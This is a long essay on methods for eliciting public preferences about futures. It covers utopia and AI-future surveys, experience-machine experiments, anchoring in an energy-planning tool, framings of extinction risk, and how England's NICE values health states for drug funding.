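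Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias tend to sound bad for three reasons. They seem dull because they leave out the conflicts and challenges that give people something to hope for, joke about and overcome together. They seem uniform because an author who describes daily life in detail has to pick particular activities, which most readers would not choose. They seem alien because people value many things about their present lives that they could not list, and they notice that something is missing.

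Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and study. He thought that almost every sentence of a summary described an improvement for most people. But he imagined fake smiles and pressure not to complain, and he liked the place even less when he read that the community raises children collectively. Authors can avoid this reaction by being vague and promising only freedom and choice. Readers then find the world hard to picture, and each may imagine keeping whatever they like about their own life. A vague description can therefore score well because people are rating different worlds.

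Single features scored much higher than whole worlds. In *Visualizing Utopia*, a second post about the same poll, Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict and the absence of discrimination by race or gender all averaged 4.5 or more. People rating these features don't have to consider what they would give up for them. A whole world also gives people more to object to. If a description has five features and each puts off a different tenth of readers, half of all readers will dislike something about it, even though every feature has 90% approval.

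A low score therefore doesn't show that people would be unhappy in the world described, or even that they prefer the present one. Karnofsky points out that an accurate description of today might have horrified most people a thousand years ago. He suggests starting with the present and changing a few things, as in a world like today's except that nobody gets cancer. Respondents can picture such a world easily, but this method favours worlds close to the present and can't test whether people would like a society organised differently.

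Karnofsky blames the descriptions rather than the idea of utopia. That is plausible, but his poll can't distinguish people who failed to imagine a world properly from people who imagined it accurately and disliked it. Asking respondents to describe an ordinary day there would help to tell the two groups apart.

### Futures with advanced AI

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, put a survey online to accompany *Life 3.0*, a book by its co-founder Max Tegmark. The survey asked whether people wanted superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the book's twelve scenarios for the coming millennia they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the answers of the first 14,866 respondents.

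The respondents chose to take part, many of them presumably because they had come across the book or already cared about AI. A random sample of that size could estimate a percentage to within about one point, but adding more people who chose to take part for these reasons would not make this sample more typical of the public.

The scenarios also lack the precautions that Chambers and colleagues took. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two. The names include "Libertarian Utopia", "Enslaved God" and "1984", and in the summary of "Zookeeper" the surviving humans "lament their fate". In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society under strict rules and most people think this is a good thing. Their approval may sway respondents, although it could be an adaptive preference.

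Most later surveys about AI don't ask people to compare futures. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that most studies measure general attitudes to risks and benefits, and reports a survey about regulation instead. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes whether and when they expected specific outcomes, including mass unemployment, medical breakthroughs and machines beyond human control, but not whether they wanted them.

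Questions about how fast to develop AI are also a poor guide to the future people want. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that, of 2,000 American adults surveyed, 17% thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and another 40% wanted development to stop until the technology was provably safe and controllable. Many people in the larger group might happily live in a world with safe expert-level AI. Even those who answered "never" may have been predicting that nobody could make it safe, rather than judging a world in which it was safe.

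Some surveys describe each future in only a few words. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) had each participant rate a random 15 of 71 statements, such as "AI creates many jobs". In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated statements about AI in ten years' time for how likely and how good or bad they were. The statement rated most negatively was that criminals misuse AI, with an average rating of −66%.

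Respondents rated the statement that AI "destroys humanity" at −43%, slightly less negative than the statement that AI knows their secrets, at −46%. Hardly anyone can think that the end of humanity is less bad than a loss of privacy. Respondents considered the end of humanity unlikely, and may have rated it as a far-fetched idea instead of imagining that it had happened. A longer description or an instruction to assume that each event occurs might have prevented this.

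A more recent poll, by the American company Blue Rose Research, came closer to describing a world. It asked 12,000 people to imagine that robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the most common view was that every citizen should own an equal share of the robots and AI systems. More Trump voters supported sharing than opposed it, though they were somewhat more favourable to private ownership than Democrats were. Most respondents did not welcome being free to pursue their own interests instead of working. Even among young people and non-voters, who liked the idea more than others did, fewer than 30% thought it was good. More people wanted the government to guarantee jobs than to pay everyone a basic income.

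Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, concludes that policymakers should look into a job guarantee. The poll is a reason to take the loss of purpose seriously, but it doesn't show that guaranteed jobs would provide what people would miss. If machines can do nearly everything, a guaranteed job might consist of work that nobody needs. Respondents' attachment to paid work could also be an adaptive preference. A fuller survey would describe one world with guaranteed jobs and another with a basic income, including what people do all day in each and how their neighbours regard them.

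### What a single sitting can show

None of these surveys collected rankings from the same person on two different days. The pandemic experiments produced similar averages a year apart with new scenario texts and new participants, which is good evidence that the overall preference did not depend on one wording. But averages can stay the same while many individuals change their minds in opposite directions. The second experiment also took only about five minutes. Participants gave their initial preferences right after reading the text, and may have had further thoughts the next day.

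People also fill gaps in a description with their own assumptions. When Fairbrother and colleagues asked whether the world's population should grow, respondents in Sweden, Spain and China were more supportive if they were told that growth would not affect living standards. Many had evidently assumed that a larger population would make people poorer. A page-long scenario leaves out far more than a single question does, and two people who rank it first may have filled the gaps differently.

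Researchers could reduce their own influence by letting the public write the scenarios. In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), respondents wrote stories about how chatbots might affect society. The researchers asked for creative, plausible stories and promised a bonus for the tenth they judged best. This gave respondents a reason to write what the researchers would like, and a plausible future may not be one the respondents want. Participants in a workshop described in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) pictured the world they would like to live in ten years from now. They agreed on themes such as justice, community and democratic control, but people who attend a workshop on openness in AI probably already share many values.

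*Preferences for the long-term future*, a 2019 research proposal later posted online, listed several weaknesses of surveys about the long-term future. Most had used small, unrepresentative samples. Some had described futures that maximise one thing people value and remove everything else, which tends to repel respondents. The proposal recommended detailed scenarios, large representative samples from several countries, and experiments within each survey to test how easily different wording, facts or arguments change answers. Its author abandoned the idea. None of the surveys of AI futures described above follows all three recommendations.

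The author also doubted whether better surveys would be enough. The distant future may be so strange that no scenario that researchers can write today will resemble it. People's intuitions may also suit their present surroundings and mislead them about a very different world. Both doubts apply much less to Australia in 2050, when many of today's respondents will still be alive, than to Tegmark's scenarios about the coming millennia.

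## Experiments that change the description, the information or the starting point

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic spent decades studying constructed preferences, which people form while answering, and collected the research in *The Construction of Preference* (2006). Their best-known experiments paired a bet that had a high chance of a small prize with one that had a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but set a higher selling price on the second. Someone with a settled ranking would put the same bet first both times. The usual explanation is that people think about the chance of winning when they choose and about the size of the prize when they set a price.

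People have less need to construct an answer when they can remember one. A woman who has had both a 20-minute commute and an hour-long one knows how much she minds the difference. But if she is asked how much of the country's electricity should come from power stations that capture their carbon emissions, she probably remembers nothing useful and is more likely to rely on whatever the questionnaire supplies, such as an attractive label or the first number on the screen.

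She may also know which way her preference goes but not how strong it is. Costa-Font and Cowell suspected that people construct precise preferences about inequality only when asked for them in a survey. This would fit the finding that Americans wanted more equality whether the question used percentages or averages, but how much more they wanted differed greatly between the two.

A constructed preference can still be a good guide, since anyone who thinks carefully about a new kind of future for the first time has to construct one. But it is a problem if the answer depends on something irrelevant to the world described. Researchers can test for this by giving similar groups different versions of a question.

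### Leaving the experience machine

Researchers can change the starting point. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they wanted. They would float in a tank while believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. Many philosophers took such refusals as strong evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it.

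Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's story to 79 first-year students, and 84% preferred reality. But these students already lived in reality. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, had reversed the story by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in a machine and that they could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for three versions.

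| What students read about their real life | Chose to return to reality |
| --- | --- |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people dislike abandoning the life they know, whether it is real or virtual. Psychologists use the term "status quo bias" for an unjustified preference for the current state of affairs.

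The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* contrasts the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine with the 13% who would leave De Brigard's. This exaggerates the effect of the starting point, because those students would have been leaving for prison. The 54% who would leave in another version are a fairer comparison. If the two groups of students were otherwise alike, and nobody would switch from both starting points, then 54% would choose reality from either start, 16% would choose the machine from either start, and 30% would stay where they were. But De Brigard had only 24 students for each version, and Weijers's students may have differed from them in other ways.

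Staying put also means keeping one's friends and family, which is a good reason to stay rather than a bias. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in an experience machine, and 42% said yes. Another 101 read that everyone close to them had already moved into machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and 68% of them said yes. So some of what looks like attachment to the present is attachment to particular people. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that risk aversion may influence the choice.

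Weijers had earlier tried to remove such influences one at a time. In his study, 16% of students would enter Nozick's original machine. The share rose by 16 percentage points when he rewrote the story to reduce irrelevant worries, and by another 12 when students chose for a stranger named Boris instead of themselves. It rose by a further 12, to about 55%, when Boris had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it. Only this last change isolates the starting point, so status quo bias probably explains much less of the original refusal than the total rise of about 40 points suggests.

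Misunderstanding explains some of the rest. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Philosophical training did not help much. In a 2018 study by the philosopher Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made such errors, compared with 39% of the non-philosophers who chose it.

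Even an unbiased majority for the machine would not mean that people care only about pleasure, because in the version about Boris, life in the machine was far more enjoyable than real life. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people said that Boris should choose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 indicated that it made no difference.

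Weijers's 55% and Rowland's 90% are compatible. The two stories offer different options, so a person who values reality but would give it up for enough pleasure would choose the machine in one and reality in the other without changing her preference.

### The reversal test

Status quo bias also affects ordinary decisions. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports two experiments, each with just over 300 Americans, that repeated four decisions from a classic 1988 study. The bias appeared clearly in three of the four decisions, including one about how to divide a budget.

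Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect this bias in opinions about large changes to human life. Their main example is a technology that would make people more intelligent. Someone who thinks this would be bad should say whether making people less intelligent would be good. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she has to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. If she can't, she probably prefers it only because it is the present level. LessWrong's *Reversal test* applies the same reasoning to people who object to longer lifespans.

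An interviewer could use the test on the man who works 45 hours a week and calls a 24-hour week aimless. The interviewer would ask him about a 60-hour week. If he dislikes that too, he needs a reason why his own hours are about right. He may have one, since his pay, his children's school day and his friends' free time fit around those hours. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify a preference for the status quo. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way to justify it, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

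The test needs a quantity that can go up or down, but whole societies usually differ in too many ways at once. In that case, the interviewer can swap the starting point, as De Brigard did. Half the respondents imagine living in world X and consider a move to world Y, and the other half imagine living in Y and consider a move to X. Both groups read that the move would cost nothing and that everyone they know would come too. If many more people choose X when they start in X than when they start in Y, moving costs and the loss of friends can't easily explain the difference. A real transition would involve both, so the interviewer should ask about them separately.

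### Example futures in an energy tool

People who design a future themselves also need a starting point. In 2011 the British government launched my2050, an online tool for designing the country's energy system in 2050. Users adjust 14 sliders, each with four settings from 0 (no extra effort) to 3 (the most effort). Seven control energy supply, such as nuclear power, offshore wind and biofuels, and seven control demand, such as how people travel and how warm they keep their homes. The tool shows whether the design would cut carbon emissions to 20% of their 1990 level and whether the country would produce enough energy. Users can submit a design only if it meets the carbon target.

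*Effects of exemplar scenarios on public preferences for energy futures* (Demski, Spence and Pidgeon, 2017) used the tool in a survey of British adults in August 2012. Participants were told to create a future they would like to live in, while being realistic. The survey company randomly assigned them to one of three versions until it had filled each version's quotas for age, region and so on. In the main version, used by 1,800 people, every slider started at 0. Another 204 people started with a complete high-technology future, with nuclear power, biofuels and carbon capture at 3 and wind power at 0. The remaining 210 started with a future based on renewable energy and lifestyle changes, with offshore wind at 3 and nuclear power and carbon capture at 0. Both example futures already met the target, and users could change any slider.

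Demski and colleagues expected the examples to act as anchors, as an equal 20% may have done in the wealth questions. The table combines the shares of people who finished with a slider at 2 or 3.

| Finished at setting 2 or 3 | All sliders started at 0 | High-technology example | Low-carbon living example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon capture | 53% | 74% | 32% |
| Biofuels | 66% | 83% | 43% |
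| Nuclear power | 34% | 50% | 23% |
| Cooler homes | 59% | 50% | 83% |
| Changes in travel | 70% | 58% | 82% |
| Offshore wind | 79% | 66% | 87% |
| Home energy efficiency | 87% | 70% | 95% |

The government could have concluded that most people want a lot of carbon capture or that most people don't, depending on the example it showed them. But a clear majority wanted a lot of offshore wind in every version. In the high-technology example, the offshore wind slider started at 0, and only 8% of people left it there. Demski and colleagues therefore think people had firm preferences for renewable energy and efficiency, and weak or mixed ones about carbon capture, nuclear power and biofuels.

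The sliders that started at 0 do not show what people would have chosen without an anchor, because 0 is also a starting value. The tool also called carbon capture "clean coal and gas", which may have made that option more popular in all three versions.

Anchoring may not explain the whole difference. Someone who mainly wanted to meet the carbon target could submit either example almost unchanged. Many sliders describe means rather than ends, and a person can reasonably have no preference between two low-carbon power stations that would give her the same bills, risks and landscape. But the examples also influenced choices about cooler homes and changes in travel, which affect daily life directly.

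People who started from an example spent less time with the tool, with average times ranging from about 9 to 12.5 minutes across the three versions. But people were equally happy with their finished designs in all three, so asking people if they are satisfied with their answers is a poor way to detect anchoring.

People's wider attitudes also shifted slightly after they used the tool, whichever version they used. They became more willing to cut their own energy use, more favourable to renewable energy and less favourable to fossil fuels, but their concern about climate change did not change. Demski and colleagues suggest that the tool strengthened views people already had. However, the study had no comparison group that answered the same questions twice without using the tool in between, so the shifts could be an effect of answering twice.

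One recommended method is to show people several contrasting scenarios and check which preferences stay the same. This can show that an answer is unstable, but not which answer people would give after more thought.

### Reminders and new facts

Adding a sentence to a description can draw attention to a consequence that people already know about, or it can change the world they are judging. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used both kinds of addition in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, which surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction.

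Schubert and colleagues took their question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those who did whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. People who chose the second difference regarded extinction as uniquely bad, presumably because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.

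Randomly assigned groups read different descriptions. One group read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a statement that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everyone died. Another group read that the surviving humans would eventually have a very long future without war, crime or sadness, "better than today in every conceivable way".

| Judged extinction uniquely bad | No addition | Reminder | Very good future |
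| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British adults | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American adults | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | 77% |

These percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes in a different order, which slightly more people did after the reminder. Excluding them does not explain the result, since the figures as a share of everyone in the British study are 19%, 39% and 67%.

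The rise between the reminder and the very good future is consistent with people having stable preferences, because losing a wonderful future is worse than losing one that might be mediocre. It also shows that a description of a catastrophe fails the coverage test if it leaves out what would follow.

The effect of the reminder is harder to interpret. Schubert and colleagues think people neglect the long-term consequences until they are reminded of them. But the reminder also said recovery was possible, which may have been new information to participants who assumed civilisation could not survive the loss of 80% of the population. The researchers also hinted at the answer they thought was better informed by asking people to "remember" the long term. They could have tested for this with a reminder of equal length about the people who would die. If that reminder had moved answers just as far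 in the other direction, it would seem more likely that the original had steered participants than that it had corrected an oversight.

Two other versions provide indirect evidence that people focus on the victims. When the catastrophe killed zebras instead of humans, 44% of British participants judged extinction uniquely bad. When it made people infertile instead of killing them, 47% did. The infertility version had a smaller effect in the United States, where it was not statistically significant.

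People who did better on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. Among 71 people whose main cause was reducing the risk of extinction, large majorities made the same judgment with or without the description of a good future. Both results fit the idea that reflection leads to this view, but neither establishes it. People who do well on such tests differ from others in many ways, and people may devote themselves to preventing extinction because they already thought it uniquely bad.

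### Lessons before the question

Other researchers have tried to improve people's understanding before recording their preferences. In *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018) used a survey question that often produces surprising answers. Respondents read that the richest fifth of people in England live 74 years in full health on average, and the poorest fifth 62 years. They then choose between two health programmes seven times. Programme A always adds seven years for the richest fifth and three for the poorest. Programme B adds three years for the richest, but its benefit for the poorest shrinks from eight years to two over the seven choices.

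| Years B adds for the poorest | Sum of B's two gains (A's is always 10) | What choosing B over A means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 11 | More health overall and less inequality |
| 7 | 10 | The same total and less inequality |
| 5 | 8 | Less health overall, but more for the poorest |
| 3 | 6 | Less for the richest and no more for the poorest |
| 2 | 5 | Less for both groups |

In earlier studies many respondents, sometimes a majority, kept choosing B even when it helped nobody. They may have meant it, but Cookson and colleagues suspected that some had focused on the gap between rich and poor and overlooked the total.

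The researchers recruited 60 members of the public in York in 2014 and excluded one who had clearly misunderstood the question. They randomly assigned 29 of the rest to a paper questionnaire and 30 to a spreadsheet with a slider, which immediately showed how each choice would affect total health and inequality. Both groups then watched an animated debate between characters with rival views, answered questions about it and completed the same questionnaire again.

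Cookson and colleagues called people strict egalitarians if they cared only about the poorest or about reducing the gap, whatever happened to total health. In the paper group, the share of strict egalitarians fell from 76% before the video to 21% afterwards. In the spreadsheet group, it was 23% before the video, and the video had no significant effect on that group's answers.

The median respondent still gave the poorest high priority. After the video, the typical answer in the paper group implied that a small health gain for the poorest fifth was worth 7 times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth, compared with 2.6 times in the spreadsheet group. The lessons therefore made people more willing to accept trade-offs but did not remove their concern about inequality.

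Two quite different lessons reduced strict egalitarianism to almost the same level, which suggests that the original 76% was not a settled view. But after the video, only one of the 29 people in the paper group put total health first or favoured the richest, compared with 11 of the 30 in the spreadsheet group. The slider started at the end of the scale that favoured the richest, so it may have anchored answers, as the sliders in my2050 did.

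The video may have introduced its own biases. It called the strictest egalitarian character a "Socialist", and a character labelled "pragmatic" had the last and longest speech. But the egalitarian spoke first and was the only character to speak twice. Nobody completed the paper questionnaire twice without seeing the video, so some of the change may have come from answering a second time. People in the paper group could also discuss the questions while they answered. The day had begun with a presentation about health inequality, which may have made the first answers more egalitarian than usual.

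Cookson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the lessons improved understanding or pushed people towards particular answers, because they didn't ask respondents to explain their thinking. They don't claim that the later answers are closer to the truth.

Other researchers have used the video, but there is no agreed standard. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* reports an inequality aversion measure of 10.95 from a survey that included the video, compared with 28.9 in an earlier study without it. The surveys differed in other ways too, so the video may explain only part of the gap. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* kept the standard question to allow comparison between countries, but acknowledges that its presentation of the choices probably had effects of unknown size.

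### Decision pathway surveys

A decision pathway survey leads each respondent through linked questions about values and consequences, and earlier answers can determine what comes next, whereas a lesson gives everyone the same material whether or not it concerns anything they care about. Robin Gregory and colleagues have used this kind of survey to study opinions about climate engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate).

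Suppose a woman taking a survey prefers a world with a 24-hour working week. When asked what matters most in that choice, she picks time with her parents over income or public services. On the next screen, she reads that shorter hours would also apply to care workers, so her parents would have fewer visits from professionals. She still prefers the shorter week. When asked how many lost visits would change her mind, she says more than two a week.

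An ordinary survey would have recorded only that she wanted a 24-hour week. The pathway also records her reason and one thing that would change her mind. If experts later predict that her parents would lose three visits a week, researchers will know that her first answer no longer applies. A man who chose the same world for its quiet roads would have followed a different pathway, and news about care visits might make no difference to him.

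But whoever writes the survey decides which consequences follow which values. If everyone who mentions family is shown a drawback of the shorter week, while everyone who mentions income is shown a benefit, the survey will move the two groups in opposite directions. The questions can also lead people to justify their first answer instead of reconsidering it. Researchers can check for both problems by randomizing the order of the branches and by giving a comparison group all the same facts on one page. If people who answer the linked questions remember the facts better and their answers depend less on the order, the questions have probably helped them. A difference in answers alone would not show which group understood the choice better.

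### Telling understanding from presentation

When two versions of a question contain the same facts and allow the same answers, any systematic difference between the groups' answers comes from presentation. The two forms of the wealth question meet this condition, and the three versions of my2050 nearly do. When one version adds a fact, people who change their answers may be responding sensibly to the fact, or to the emphasis it received. Comparing average answers cannot show which.

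A better test combines different starting points with help meant to improve understanding. Demski and colleagues found that support for high levels of carbon capture differed by 42 percentage points between the group that saw one example and the group that saw the other. Researchers could repeat the experiment and give half of each group a balanced lesson about carbon capture. The last two rows of this table are invented results.

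| Support for high levels of carbon capture | High-technology example | Low-carbon living example | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without a lesson | 74% | 32% | 42 points |
| With a lesson, result 1 | 58% | 50% | 8 points |
| With a lesson, result 2 | 89% | 47% | 42 points |

In result 1, people's answers depend much less on where the sliders started, as we would expect if the lesson helped people work out what they wanted. In result 2, the lesson raises support in both groups, but their answers still depend just as much on the example, so the lesson has persuaded people without making their preferences more stable.

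Cookson and colleagues' experiment can serve as a small version of this test, because it combined two question formats with a video. The video mostly removed the format's effect on the share of strict egalitarians, which had been 53 percentage points higher on paper than on the spreadsheet. It reduced the effect much less at the other end of the scale, where the share who put total health first or favoured the richest was 43 points higher on the spreadsheet before the video and still 33 points higher afterwards.

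A narrower gap doesn't by itself show that people understood the issue, because an hour-long lecture praising carbon capture might also bring both groups to 95%. Researchers also need to vary the lesson. They could make several versions of the video with a different character speaking last, or have supporters and opponents of carbon capture each write a version from an agreed list of facts. If people reach similar conclusions whichever version they see, the lesson's slant probably didn't cause the narrower gap.

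Researchers can also test comprehension before and after the lesson by asking respondents to say in their own words what happens to each group if they choose programme B in the last pair. If most of those who change their answers got this wrong before the lesson and right after it, their first answers were probably due to misunderstanding. If people who understood the choice all along change just as often, the lesson either gave them a new reason or pushed them towards an answer. An interviewer can then show them both of their answers, ask which they now endorse and why, and ask again a month later without repeating the lesson.

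Some gaps will remain even after a good lesson. Researchers should then report the results from each starting point separately, because averaging 74% and 32% would give the false impression that about half the public has a settled preference for carbon capture.

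## How health systems use public valuations of illness

Health services have to put numbers on public preferences because they can't pay for every treatment. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which medicines the National Health Service should fund. For more than twenty years it has divided the work much as Hanson would divide government. Members of the public rate how good or bad it would be to live in various states of health, and analysts use clinical trials to estimate which treatments lead to those states.

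### Describing and valuing a state of health

NICE prefers to describe adults' health with the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, patients tick one of five levels for each, such as "I have moderate pain or discomfort". Each patient's answers form a five-digit code for one of 3,125 possible health states. 11111 means no problems, 21111 means slight problems with walking and no others, and 55555 is the worst state. The descriptions don't mention diseases or treatments, just as descriptions of possible worlds don't mention policies.

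Members of the public value these states through the time trade-off, which *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. An interviewer asks someone to compare ten years in a state with a shorter life in full health, and varies the length of the shorter life until the two seem equally good. If seven years in full health seem as good as ten years in the state, the state is worth 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7, on a scale where full health is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0.

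If someone would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state, the interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten bad years. If the person thinks these twenty years are as good as six years in full health, the state has a value of (6 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.4. The lowest possible value is −1.

Unlike the gambles described earlier, these questions involve no odds, so a preference for certainty can't distort the answers, but feelings about time can. A mother who wants to see her children grow up may refuse to give up any years, which would make the health state look milder than she thinks it is.

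### From a value to a funding decision

Analysts multiply the value of a health state by the years a patient spends in it to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years in a state valued at 0.7 equal 7 QALYs, as do seven years in full health.

Suppose patients with a painful joint disease can expect ten years in a state worth 0.6. A new drug moves half of them to a state worth 0.8, doesn't change how long they live, and costs £30,000 more per patient than the present treatment. The average gain is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) × 10 = 1 QALY, so the drug costs £30,000 per QALY. Since April 2026 NICE has used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so this drug would have a reasonable chance of approval. (The example ignores the lower weight that analysts usually give to later years.)

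| | Patients who improve | Value of the first state | Value of the better state | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First estimate | 50% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | £30,000 |
| A new trial finds a smaller effect | 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | £60,000 |
| The public thinks the first state is milder | 50% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | £60,000 |

Either new evidence about the drug or new public values can reverse the decision. But the government chose the current threshold for how much money a QALY is worth, and the public's values don't determine it.

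A QALY normally counts the same whoever gains it, so QALYs do not reflect the aversion to health inequality that many people express. NICE makes one exception. According to its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), committees can multiply the QALY gain by 1.2 or 1.7 if a condition causes patients to lose a large amount or share of the healthy life they would otherwise expect.

### Collecting the British values

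A value set is a list of the values of every EQ-5D state. Researchers have produced three that matter for England.

| | Main interviews | Value of the worst state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK, three-level questionnaire (1997) | early 1990s, time trade-off | −0.594 |
| England, five-level questionnaire (2018) | 996 people, time trade-off and choices between states | −0.285 |
| UK, five-level questionnaire (2026) | 1,200 people in 2023, time trade-off | −0.567 |

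NICE refused to use the 2018 set. Independent reviewers had found that many answers fell on easy numbers such as 0, 0.5 and 1, that some people gave a worse state a higher value than a milder one, and that answers depended on the interviewer. The set's developers disputed some of these criticisms. Meanwhile, NICE asked analysts to convert five-level answers to the values from the 1990s.

Researchers designed the 2023 interviews to avoid these problems. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports that the sample matched the UK population on age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group, and that 92% of the interviews took place by video. Under the protocol Rowen and colleagues had published, participants first practised on five states, including needing a wheelchair. They then valued ten states, saw the ranking their answers implied, and pointed out any values they wanted to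 reconsider. The researchers left those values out of the analysis.

This last step moves the answers a little closer to reflective preferences, because people can see where they contradicted themselves. But participants could withdraw a value, not replace it. They also may not have thought for long. Each valuation concerned an imagined decade of illness, and the protocol's minimum time for all ten was five minutes.

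Together, participants valued only 102 of the 3,125 states. A statistical model estimated the rest, largely by assuming that each problem lowers the value by a fixed amount regardless of the person's other problems.

Anxiety or depression and usual activities now carry more weight than they did in the 1990s values, while mobility and self-care carry less. Pain is still the biggest concern, according to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* by OHE, a health economics research group. Attitudes to mental health may have changed, but the questionnaire and the interviews changed too, so nobody can tell how much of the shift is a change in what people want.

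Comparing the two five-level sets gives a rough test of how stable the public's values are. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, used both to score the same 7,169 adults. The averages were almost identical, at 0.891 with the new set and 0.885 with the 2018 one, but among people who called their own health very bad they were 0.243 and 0.313 respectively. The public's values therefore seem fairly stable for the mild problems most people have, and less so for severe illness, which fewer people know from experience. Differences in the samples, interview tasks and statistical models could also explain the gap.

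NICE adopted the new set on 27 August 2026, after commissioning a study of how it would have affected 39 past funding decisions. Under the new values, the cost per QALY of cancer medicines fell by a median of 12%. For medicines that treat other conditions without extending life, such as those for migraine and psoriasis, it rose by a median of 59%, which would turn £22,000 per QALY into £35,000. These costs changed because the new set gives most states higher values and puts mild and moderate states closer together. An extra year of life in imperfect health therefore counts for more, and an improvement from moderate to mild illness counts for less.

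NICE acknowledges that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports the pharmaceutical industry's view that patients could lose access to some medicines. The industry has a financial interest in saying so, but NICE's own figures also support this view.

### Healthy people expect illness to feel worse than it does

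Most people who value a state of health are imagining it. In 1978 Sackett and Torrance found that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people thought it would be 0.39. Researchers have since found similar gaps for other serious conditions. These gaps may arise because healthy people misjudge what illness is like, or because patients say their lives are better than they feel.

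Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested both explanations by measuring people's moods during daily life. They recruited 49 patients with kidney failure, who spent about three hours on a blood-filtering machine three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random, usually once in every 90 minutes of the day. At each beep, they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards, they estimated their typical mood and imagined living in other circumstances.

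| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate of a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined life without ever having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about a point, from 0.67 to −0.38. The measured difference in mood between dialysis patients and healthy people was 0.13, which could be due to chance, although the study was too small to rule out a modest real difference.

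When patients read the same account of life on dialysis, their estimate of 0.63 was close to what they said about their own typical week, so a bad description can't explain the healthy readers' mistake. The healthy readers predicted the wrong feelings, and the main reason seems to be that they didn't foresee how far people adapt.

Patients made a similar mistake in the other direction. They thought they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above healthy people's average of 0.83. They had adapted to their illness without realizing how much.

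Only about a third of the patients approached took part, but those who declined reported similar moods on a questionnaire. Patients might also mean something different by "very pleasant" than healthy people do. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a test of this possibility with other illnesses. Patients with diabetes or emphysema and healthy people rated 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia. The two groups used the scale in the same way, but the patients rated their own condition more favourably than healthy people did.

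Healthy people would also make mistakes if they assumed that patients get used to any illness. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Patients adapted to a permanent colostomy but not to one that surgeons might later reverse.

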